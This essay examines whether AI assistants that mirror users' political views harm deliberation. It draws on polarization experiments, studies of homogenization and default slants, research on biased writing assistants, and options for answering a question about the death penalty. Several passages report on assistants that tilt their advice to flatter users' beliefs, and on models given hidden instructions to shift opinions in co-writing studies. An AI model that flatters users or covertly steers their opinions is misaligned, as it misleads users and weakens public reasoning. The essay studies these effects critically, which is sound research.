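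An even-handed assistant only partly meets that demanding standard. But Mill also said that when no real opponents exist, people must imagine them and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think of. A language model can do this well on request. A mirroring assistant does it least for users who have already said which side they are on, although they have the greatest need to hear opposing arguments.

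Laws force people to comply whether or not they agree, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a law is legitimate only if those affected could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. Citizens therefore owe each other justifications. If the nurse's side wins, her brother has to live under a law he finds abhorrent, and some prisoners will die because of it. An assistant that mirrors her gives her reasons that already convince her, but to justify the law to him, she needs reasons that answer his objections, and she won't find those until she knows what his objections are.

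In a 2011 paper, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others rather than for thinking alone. In their view, people are biased and lazy when they look for reasons to support their own position, but fairly demanding when they judge someone else's reasons. Two people who disagree therefore correct each other, while a person thinking alone mostly collects support for what they already believe. One piece of evidence is an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, in which 9% of people working alone solved Peter Wason's four-card logic puzzle, compared with 75% of small groups that talked it over.

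If Mercier and Sperber are right, the nurse is already good at finding arguments for her own side, but she can't easily scrutinize them alone as closely as she would her brother's. An assistant that mirrors her views makes this weakness worse by giving her more arguments for them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore applies similar reasoning to whole societies. *Democratic Reason* argues that large and varied groups can make better decisions than small groups of clever people, because their members notice different things and make different mistakes. Mirroring leaves varied opinions in place, and may even protect them, but variety helps a group only if its members exchange what they know.

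Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, draw on this tradition to argue that AI should help citizens deliberate. Participants in organized forums learn facts, move toward more moderate positions and become readier to accept outcomes they didn't want. But a citizens' assembly typically has only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarize thousands of contributions, translate between languages and prompt people to reflect, while letting them draw their own conclusions. They think assistants built to satisfy users will undermine deliberation, because users may prefer validation to challenge.

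Their evidence comes mostly from events with facilitators, balanced briefings and people who agreed to take part, so it is a poor baseline for judging ordinary chatbot use. Someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty probably wouldn't have joined a citizens' assembly instead, and mirroring can only harm deliberation that would otherwise have happened. It could do so by replacing conversations with people who disagree or by making those conversations worse.

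### Enclaves and the deliberative system

Defenders of mirroring can draw on the work of some theorists of deliberation. Jane Mansbridge argued in the 1990s that people with little power need protected spaces, or enclaves, where they can work out their ideas among allies before facing a hostile public. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for warning about echo chambers, agrees that enclaves have this benefit. In mixed groups, people of low status tend to speak less and others tend to ignore them, so some views might never be heard unless like-minded people first develop them together. Similarly, a tenant who has never argued with a landlord might work out their case with a sympathetic assistant first.

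Sunstein also thinks enclaves are dangerous. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado in small groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, most groups had become more extreme and their members' views more alike. Sunstein thinks this happens partly because members hear a lopsided set of arguments, and partly because they want the others to think well of them and grow more confident when others agree. A mirroring assistant provides lopsided arguments and some confidence, but its user has no group to impress, which may be one reason Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't become more extreme.

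The enclave argument supports helping users make their case on request better than it supports mirroring. Members of an enclave know they are among allies, and Mansbridge wanted them to move back and forth between the enclave and the wider public. A tenant who asks whether a rent increase is fair, and gets her own side's case presented as an assessment, doesn't know she is hearing only one side and so has no reason to look for others. Members of a real enclave also contribute their own experience, whereas an assistant that mirrors a user returns her own view with better support.

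Mansbridge's later work suggests a broader reply. In 2012 she and others argued that theorists should judge deliberation across a whole society instead of in each part of it. A campaign office is one-sided, but it contributes to public debate because its rivals have offices too. An assistant could likewise mirror its users without harm if they encountered opposing views at work, in the news or over dinner. An essay on echo chambers published by Brewminate (2025) argues that most people do, and that real epistemic bubbles may hardly exist. Relatively few voters also used chatbots for political information until recently. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that 13% of eligible UK voters had done so in the week before the 2024 election.

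This reply is strong for now, but it gets weaker as people replace search engines and newspapers with assistants. It also depends on people noticing when they need another source. *The Chat-Chamber Effect* found that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, could give people incorrect information that suited their views, and that they didn't verify it. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied Google, ChatGPT and an AI version of Bing, and found that narrow questions and narrowly relevant answers together reinforce what people already believe. Changing what the system returned helped more than trying to change how people searched. So giving users a broader answer probably does more good than telling them to look elsewhere.

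Contact with opponents elsewhere also tends to be poor. Mill wanted people to hear the strongest case for the other side, but the opponents they meet on social media are often rude. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes several experiments in which showing people opposing political content either had no effect or increased polarization. The paper warns that chatbots trained to give neutral answers could provoke the same reaction.

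### Who loses most from a tailored answer

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a formal model of political tailoring to reach a conclusion that goes against the usual idea of an echo chamber. In their model, the assistant has relevant information that the user lacks, such as whether executions deter murder. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

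A sophisticated user expects the tilt and corrects for it. But Egorov and Sonin show that this user still learns less than they would from an impartial adviser, because the assistant's message depends less on the truth. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that executions "probably deter some murders" whether the evidence is good or mediocre. She can discount its enthusiasm, but she still can't tell which kind of evidence exists. A user who doesn't expect the tilt does even worse, because they mistake an accommodating answer for information.

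Surprisingly, the distortion matters most when a person's political preferences and factual beliefs diverge, and least when they agree. A committed supporter of the death penalty who is sure that it deters murder already believes what she would like to believe, so flattery can presumably change little. It could do much more harm to a supporter who suspects that the death penalty doesn't deter anyone. If that holds outside the model, mirroring mainly harms conflicted people rather than entrenched partisans. That would be bad for deliberation, because people with doubts are the most likely to change their minds for good reasons.

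Mirroring may also harm people other than the user. Konigsberg's *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026) extends the simulations by Chandra and colleagues by adding a person who talks to the user after the user has consulted a sycophantic chatbot. Konigsberg argues that this person is harmed too, so one user's caution can't protect everybody. The nurse's brother might never open a chatbot and still hear its selection of facts from her, and give them more weight because his sister has "looked into it". This result is still theoretical, and it also has a hopeful side, because he can object and she can take his objections back to the chatbot.

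### A machine with nothing at stake

Even an assistant that challenges its users may be no substitute for a human opponent. Burns (2025) argues in *AI Isn't Biased Enough* that "an unbiased interlocutor, in the final instance, is no interlocutor at all". In Burns's view, people defend their ideas tenaciously because those ideas grow out of their lives, and this friction makes an exchange productive. A chatbot takes whatever position its makers or users request, so it has no stake in its arguments even when it contradicts someone.

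Models seem to change their stated positions more easily than people do. In the conversations about opinions that Jiang, Guo and Wu (2026) studied, the model's stated position moved more than the participant's, and personalization increased the movement on both sides. Both were most likely to shift when participants told personal stories. A model that concedes in response to a personal story gives the user little practice for public debate.

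Burns's objection weakens the case that talking with an assistant could count as deliberation in Habermas's sense, because a chatbot isn't subject to the law and nobody owes it a justification. It does less damage to Mercier and Sperber's argument, which requires only that people fairly consider someone else's reasons. A strong objection about wrongful convictions is just as strong when it comes from software. Talking with an assistant could therefore be good preparation for deliberation without being part of it, but it would be bad preparation if the assistant mirrored the user's views.

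Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position and added no information. People took less extreme positions afterwards, apparently because they had thought more about how others see the issue, not because their arguments had improved. If so, an assistant can help people prepare for deliberation without arguing against them, as long as it doesn't do their reasoning for them and then praise it.

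### When the chatbot has a party

Apart from bubbles, which concern what people know, much of the worry about democracy is about how people feel about each other. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one, usually rated on "thermometers" from 0 to 100. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could narrow this gap, varying the chatbot's party and its opinion separately.

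In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue they cared about and wrote down their position. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which posed as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot posing as a Republican who also opposed them. In real life, party and opinion usually go together, which makes it hard to tell whether people react to a stranger's party or to what the stranger says. Kim and colleagues compared the other versions of the chatbot with the one that agreed with participants and shared their party, because most political talk takes place among people who agree.

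| Chatbot | Affective polarization (points) | Satisfaction (5-point scale) | Willingness to have such talks again (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Participants started out 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other, so the largest effect removed about a ninth of the gap. Kim and colleagues estimate from national trends that a two-point change reverses roughly three years of growing hostility. The effect of the disagreeing opponent is less certain than the others, because it disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers suspect that the instruction to stay civil produced some of this effect.

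The two main effects both count as less polarization, but they came about differently. After talking to someone from the other party who agreed with them, people felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party and thought its members' views were much closer to their own. After talking to someone from their own party who disagreed with them, they mainly felt colder toward their own party. The first effect is the only one that sounds like an improvement in how citizens treat each other, and the only one that held among Republicans as well as Democrats.

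Kim and colleagues think surprise explains the pattern. A Democrat learns nothing new from a Republican who argues like a Republican, but one who agrees with her weakens the link she had assumed between party and opinion. This might also explain why showing people opposing content so often fails. The effect occurred even though participants' own positions became neither more nor less extreme, including on the issue they had discussed.

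When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least a month later, the differences in warmth had gone. The only lasting effect was that people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw themselves as further from that party's views. Organized deliberation may have longer-lasting effects, though it takes far more than four messages. Enríquez and colleagues cite work by the political scientist James Fishkin in which reductions in hostility persisted.

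The experiment doesn't establish that mirroring polarizes people. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the mirroring chatbot raised hostility, lowered it or left it unchanged, only that the other chatbots left people less hostile than it did. Kim and colleagues warn that sycophantic models could set off a feedback loop in which partisans seek validation and get it. But an ordinary assistant, unlike the study's chatbots, doesn't claim to belong to a party. If conservatives think of ChatGPT as left-leaning, its agreement might work a little like agreement from the study's opposing-party chatbot and warm them toward liberals. Nobody has tested that guess, but it is as consistent with these results as the feedback loop is.

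In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o, which answered as a typical member of the other party, how that party thinks about environmental policy. Afterwards they estimated the party's views more accurately and rated it 4.3 points warmer than before. Those who had started with bigger misconceptions gained more, which suggests that much partisan dislike is aimed at opinions the other side doesn't hold. An assistant that agreed with a user's caricature of the other party would leave these easily corrected misconceptions in place.

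### Debate, discussion and arguing the other side

Along with surprise and information, the format of a conversation might affect hostility. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on topics such as voting by mail. Most argued with a chatbot, in an adversarial debate or a collaborative discussion, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

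Hearing counterarguments reduced partisan feeling by 0.21 SD more than having to make them did, at least immediately. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on classroom research. Among people defending their own view, partisan feeling fell from its starting level by 0.34 SD in debates and 0.27 SD in discussions, which was not a significant difference. So facing a firm opponent didn't make people more partisan, as the researchers had predicted. Among people arguing against their own view, discussion reduced partisan feeling more than debate did.

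This looks much like the division of labour that Mercier and Sperber describe, in which people argue for what they believe and leave others to find the objections. The comparison with essay writers supports this. Among people defending their own view, those who faced a chatbot understood the other side's perspective much better at that moment than those who wrote an essay alone (by 0.74 SD). Among people playing devil's advocate, those who faced a chatbot understood it less well than the essay writers did (by 0.53 SD), perhaps because it is hard to take up a perspective while someone is attacking it.

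The evidence for AI debates is still weak. They reduced partisan feeling more than writing an essay did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the essay groups were tiny. More worryingly, people who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up 0.35 SD less supportive of democratic norms than the essay writers. Feeling friendlier toward opponents evidently doesn't guarantee more support for those norms.

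### Would people choose the other side?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study most liked the chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them, even though the other conversations did more to improve relations between the parties. In his post *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andrew Hall cites research for a stronger claim, that users prefer chatbots that share their politics even though these leave them less informed. Hall doesn't name the study, but it may be *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), whose 1,000 participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions. Its abstract doesn't mention what participants learned, so it supports only the claim about preference.

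Other evidence on learning is indirect. Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot raised political knowledge as much as searching the web did, so ordinary assistants are unlikely to leave people generally ignorant. But they compared chatbots with search, not matched chatbots with unmatched ones. The number game results make it plausible that people learn less from matched chatbots, but that claim needs its own experiment.

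People's preferences depend heavily on the options they are given. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) let people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning bot by 64.2% of conservatives. When a neutral option exists, many people take it. In Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, gave people a news app that let them adjust how articles were written. A significant minority wanted news that matched their politics, but most wanted more facts and less opinion, and this preference persisted.

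*Designed to Agree* cites a survey in which people said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. Social media was nearly three times as likely as chatbots to make them doubt their beliefs. People often click on something different from what they tell surveys they want, as the history of social media shows, but this unmet demand gives companies some room to offer broader answers without losing users.

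People's choice of assistant may be the more likely source of a real echo chamber. Politicians could use the results on right-wing arguments to persuade conservatives that mainstream assistants are biased, and a company could then sell an assistant made for conservatives. Its users would hear mostly one side and already distrust the alternatives, so both of Nguyen's conditions would hold. Liberals could move to an assistant of their own in the same way. Some mirroring in a mainstream assistant might slow this down, because people who feel that it takes their views seriously have less reason to leave. An even-handed assistant could keep them too, but only if both sides believed it was even-handed.

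## Is one common view across millions of users worse than many mirrored ones?

An assistant that ignored its users' politics would give the retired nurse and her brother the same answer about the death penalty. If that answer leaned one way, everyone else who asked would get the same slant. Mirroring may divide people, but a shared slant may pull them all toward one view. Because so many people consult the same few models, the result could be homogenization, a narrowing of the range of views in a population.

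Which is worse depends largely on the question. When a factual answer is well supported, it is good for people to converge on it. On questions of value, a common slant gives a few companies influence that nobody chose to give them. But mirroring is poor protection against this, because it can preserve party lines better than it preserves people's own opinions.

### Five users and two assistants

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Five users hold opinions on a policy ranging from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for). One assistant has a default slant of 0.5, mildly in favour, and moves each user's opinion a tenth of the way towards it. The other mirrors its users and pushes each opinion a tenth further from 0.

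| | Five users' opinions | Average | Gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After the common slant | −1.75, −0.85, 0.05, 0.95, 1.85 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| After mirroring | −2.2, −1.1, 0, 1.1, 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

The common slant shifts the average view slightly and narrows the spread of views by 10%, while mirroring leaves the average at 0 and widens the spread by 10%.

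Suppose the five then vote. Before using an assistant, two were for the policy, two were against it and one was undecided. The common slant persuades the undecided user to support the policy, which passes three to two, although nobody's view moved by more than a quarter of a point. With mirroring, the vote is still tied, but the two sides are further apart and would probably find it harder to compromise.

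The equal tenths are arbitrary, and the experiments so far don't show ordinary assistants moving people further from the center. A real assistant can also lean the same way with everyone and still mirror each user. In the Brazilian audit, nearly all the models started left of the midpoint and then shifted toward whichever side the user was on.

### The Financial Times test

In the March 2026 Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch argued that the pull toward the centre is stronger. According to the news site Hvylya, he had the main chatbots discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with simulated users. Half of these users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and half had no political background.

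Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them toward the centre-left. This nudged most users to one side, but hardliners on both the left and the right moved toward the centre on average. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held even when the chatbots had information about the user's political leanings.

He sees this as a welcome contrast with social media, which amplifies radical voices. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that his word for the effect, "technocratising", comes from the philosopher Dan Williams. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams's claim that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". That is a good argument for a common view about vaccines or the effects of tariffs. It is weaker for the death penalty, because experts on crime know more than the nurse about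 deterrence but have no special authority on what murderers deserve.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), criticized the method. The simulated users were language models, and people might not change their answers when a model does. By his account, Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). Burn-Murdoch based this on a large persuasion study in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study were told to persuade, and nothing in it supports a general 20% shift. Rosen-Birch also says the article ignored sycophancy, which seems unfair because Burn-Murdoch reports accounting for it.

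The averaging is the biggest problem, because it determines much of the result. Suppose a chatbot replies at 1.5 to a user at 2, and at −1.5 to a user at −2. It has mirrored both users, since its two answers are three points apart. But the formula then moves the users to 1.9 and −1.9, so the chatbot appears to have moderated them. Averaging can make a user's view more extreme only if the reply is more extreme than that view, and it can't show a user becoming more certain of the same position.

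This helps explain how the test's results can differ from those of *AI Pandering*, where chatbots usually converged on the user's view. Bisbee and colleagues counted how often a chatbot moved to the user's side, while Burn-Murdoch estimated where the user's views would end up. If a user is at 2 and the chatbot's reply is at 1.5, the reply can count as agreement in the first study and as moderation in the second.

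The moderating effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found among real people gives Burn-Murdoch's conclusion some support, though few of their decision tasks were political. In online political debate, however, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that comments by liberals and conservatives moved further apart in slant after ChatGPT's release. The change was enough to move a typical liberal comment into roughly the most liberal 30%. It is hard to attribute such a change to one technology, but if chatbots were pulling everyone to the centre, we would expect the gap to narrow.

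Either effect may be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to change public opinion for long.

### Which way the defaults lean

If millions of people hear the same answer, it matters what that answer favours. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several leading models the questionnaires that Danish candidates answer before elections. Their research brief, *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?*, which the University of Copenhagen summarized in April 2026, placed all of the models at the centre or to the left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats.

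The researchers then built fictitious voters from candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend parties to these voters. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, though all three are established right-wing parties.

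A simple left-wing lean wouldn't produce that pattern. The chatbots were given each voter's opinions but still sent voters to a narrow set of parties. So tailored advice can also homogenize people, by steering everyone on the right toward the same right-wing party. The study doesn't show whether anyone would follow the advice, and real voters' opinions are less complete and consistent than candidates'.

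Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo found that chatbots favor the status quo, a slant with no fixed place on the left–right scale. Their paper appeared in *Environmental Research Communications*, and ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes its main test. The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas and presented each as either a new plan or an existing one. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy, it advised against repealing it.

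Across six chatbots, the share of answers in favour of going ahead was about 70% for existing plans and 34% for new ones. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so switching to another product wouldn't help much. A gap of 36 points is large for identical trade-offs, even though some caution about change is sensible because reversing a policy has its own drawbacks.

Nobody has tested whether this pattern holds for the death penalty. If it does, the same assistant would lean toward keeping executions in Texas and toward keeping the ban on them in Michigan. It would favour the reformers' opponents in both states, and a mirroring assistant would treat the reformers better.

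A model can also pick up a slant from what it is able to read, even if no one at the AI company favours a party. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, from the newsletter Free Systems, reports on an experiment with political advice in Japan. News organizations that scrutinize politicians' claims increasingly block AI companies from collecting their articles, while some campaign websites stay open. Models then treat campaign material as neutral information.

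### Slant in the sentences people write

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that people use language models most often for help with writing. A model's slant can therefore reach people who never ask for its opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue one side. People who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good. In a later survey, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Favourable suggestions shifted attitudes by 0.22 SD, and critical ones by 0.19 SD.

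With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3 stopped supporting its assigned side whenever a participant argued strongly for the other, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without it, mirroring would have weakened the model's slant for anyone with a firm view.

The experiment also suggests that people notice a slant less when they agree with it. Among participants whose own opinion matched the suggestions, 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion didn't match. The matching is imprecise because participants reported their earlier opinion only after the task. Still, an assistant with the same slant for everyone annoys some users, who may complain publicly, whereas one that mirrors each user's views gives them little reason to complain.

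Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) later extended the result to more divisive subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in the first experiment, suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of standardized testing shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

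The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see each person move toward the suggestions. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't help, even though warnings gave some protection against persuasive chatbots in conversation. However, the researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions in both experiments and measured only immediate effects.

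An unmodified model's slant is subtler. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. Yet the models' answers to direct questions favoured atheism, so testing a model's stated opinions may not reveal how it changes the opinions in other people's writing.

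Writers usually leave such drafts unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political questions, received AI-written paragraphs based on those opinions, and could edit the paragraphs to match their views. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Either the drafts were usually accurate or people accepted them without much thought.

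Writing can become more uniform without opinions becoming more uniform. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that polishing by language models reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50% but kept the core content. Abdulhai and colleagues found a more worrying effect, which went beyond style to the positions writers took. Heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer.

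### How a small slant can grow

A slant in people's posts also reaches their readers, who then write posts of their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with the same arithmetic as the five-user illustration. The AI turns an opinion x into

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position it pulls toward and m is how much of the original opinion survives. With m at 0.9 and ν at 0.5, this is the common slant in the table. In the model, people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging the one they started with, which has weight λ, and the AI-edited opinions of the people they follow. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is evenly balanced, then

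long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3, the one-off shift of 0.05 grows to about 0.09. With λ at 0.1, meaning people are less stubborn, it grows to 0.24. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% were assumed to let an AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

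Those figures depend on how stubborn people are assumed to be and on readers taking polished posts at face value. Tsirtsis and colleagues also didn't model an AI that mirrors its users. If an AI exaggerated every post in the direction the post already leaned, the average opinion might not change where people follow both sides. But where people follow only their own side, the exaggeration would presumably build up in the same way and push the two sides further apart.

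A common slant can also change overnight. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok using the published instructions for "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X, with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's comments supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. Most of this difference came from one guideline, to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The sample is small, but it shows that a company can substantially change an assistant's slant by editing one sentence of its instructions.

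### What diversity of opinion is for

Whether a narrower range of opinion is a loss depends on why diversity of opinion matters. One reason is that it helps people find the truth. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about whether executions deter murder, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all take their answer from one model that is right 90% of the time, each person is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. So a common source improves the majority's judgment only if it is more reliable than the majority would be without it, which is harder than being more reliable than most individuals.

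Real people's mistakes are far from independent, since members of the same party often hear the same false claims. That lowers the group's accuracy and makes a reliable common source more attractive. American television in the 1960s shows both the benefit and the risk of a common source. Most viewers of the evening news watched one of three networks, which gave the country a shared picture of events. But the networks relied heavily on official sources, including for much of their Vietnam War coverage.

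Mirroring adds no information to the group, although it might seem to protect the independence that Condorcet's result requires, because it leaves people with their own answers.

It is harder to argue that diversity of opinion is valuable in itself. Almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, and more disagreement about it would not be an improvement. But disagreement can still be a sign that people are thinking freely. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason under free institutions will keep disagreeing about deep moral and religious questions. If disagreement about the death penalty disappeared within ten years of everyone adopting the same assistant, we would have reason to suspect that something other than good arguments had caused the change.

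Dissent also helps protect a society against mistakes that nearly all its members share, which was part of Mill's case for it. An assistant trained on the respectable opinion of 1950 would have told nearly everyone that homosexuality was immoral. A mirroring assistant would have supported the few who disagreed, though it would also have supported those who wanted harsher punishments. Neither assistant would have helped the majority see its mistake.

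### What mirroring preserves

Mirroring can reduce the diversity of views in a population that still looks diverse. Suppose four people each hold a different combination of views on the death penalty and stricter air quality rules: one supports both, one opposes both, and the other two each support only one. An assistant knows only that two of them call themselves conservative and two liberal, and it leans toward what it expects each group to think. If it persuades them, two will support the death penalty and oppose the rules, and two will do the reverse. Polls would still show an even split on both issues, but nobody would support both or oppose both any more.

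Fu and colleagues found that models infer opinions from political labels in this way, though no experiment has shown that this inference changes people's beliefs across several issues. An assistant that responded only to opinions the user had stated would do less damage. The nurse could then support both the death penalty and strict air quality rules without the assistant treating one as a reason to argue against the other.

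People can reasonably disagree about values, but their values shouldn't determine what they believe about factual questions such as deterrence. In Egorov and Sonin's model of political advice, this happens to users who don't expect the advice to be tilted toward their views, and the population becomes more polarized. The variety that mirroring adds does little to help find the truth, because people on the same side make the same mistakes.

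The model also predicts that people who already know more receive more informative and less tilted advice. Mirroring would then widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed users, whereas a common answer would at least give both the same information. The prediction is theoretical, but auditors could test part of it. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated preferences and factual beliefs separately can reveal how far an assistant's advice depends on the truth. An auditor could pose as a supporter of the death penalty and ask whether it deters crime, first saying they believe it does and then, in a separate conversation, saying they doubt it.

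Instead of sharing one view or mirroring each user, assistants may split along ideological lines, which Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes as increasingly likely. How much harm that does depends on where each assistant stands. In the five-user illustration, suppose the two users on each side get an assistant with a mild slant toward their own side, at −0.5 or 0.5. If each user moves a tenth of the way toward their assistant's position, the average gap between the sides shrinks from 3 points to 2.8. If the assistants stand at −2 and 2 instead, the gap grows to 3.1, while the users on each side become more alike.

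## How should an assistant answer a moral or political question?

Every alternative to mirroring has drawbacks too. When the retired nurse asks whether her state should abolish the death penalty, an assistant could decline to give an opinion, set out both sides, argue for one view, question her about her own, or answer with a political slant she has openly chosen. An even-handed answer is the best default for a contested political question like hers, as long as the assistant doesn't choose facts to suit either side's feelings. It suits some other questions less well, and users may like it less than the agreement they are used to.

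### Five answers to the nurse

The simplest option is for the assistant to say only that it doesn't take positions on capital punishment. Nobody could accuse the company of pushing a view, but the nurse would get no help, which matters most when she has few other sources of it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people came to Claude for information, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Californians voted on ballot measures to abolish the death penalty in 2012 and 2016. Outright requests for a choice are rare, though. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found such requests in about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one for every 50 about elections or voting.

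On personal questions, declining to judge can have much the same effect as agreeing. When Ryu and colleagues' chatbot withheld judgment on moral dilemmas, people's confidence in their choices rose almost as much as when it praised them.

An even-handed answer could be short. Supporters of the death penalty think that some murderers deserve to die and that execution is the only sure way to stop a killer from killing again. Opponents point out that courts convict innocent people and can't reverse an execution, and many think the state has no right to kill prisoners at all. A 2012 National Research Council review concluded that existing studies couldn't show whether executions raise, lower or don't affect the murder rate. Most American studies find that executing prisoners costs more than imprisoning them for life. The nurse would still have to weigh all this herself, which may frustrate her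 if she wanted advice.

The assistant could also argue for abolition, on the grounds that the risk of killing an innocent person outweighs any benefit researchers have demonstrated. If it would tell her brother the same, it isn't mirroring. She can see which side it takes, and she can examine its reasons and reject them. The drawback is that the same opinion, which may be an accident of training, reaches millions of other people. This matters little where nearly everyone agrees. An assistant asked whether slavery was wrong should say yes rather than list pros and cons. It also matters less in private quarrels, where someone who asks "was I wrong?" usually wants a judgment and the right one varies from case to case.

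An assistant using Socratic questioning might ask the nurse what she thinks punishment is for, and whether she would still support executions if they deterred nobody. She would do the reasoning herself and might discover what her view depends on. But this takes patience, and someone who has to fill in a ballot tonight may not have much. Questions can also steer people as effectively as facts can. An assistant that asks only about wrongful convictions is arguing for abolition without saying so.

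Finally, the nurse could choose a slant. Suppose she is Catholic and asks for an answer based on her Church's teaching. The assistant would have to tell her that the Church has called the death penalty inadmissible since 2018. So even a slant she has chosen can produce an answer she doesn't want. The risk is that she forgets she chose it and mistakes later answers for general assessments.

### Why no answer is fully neutral

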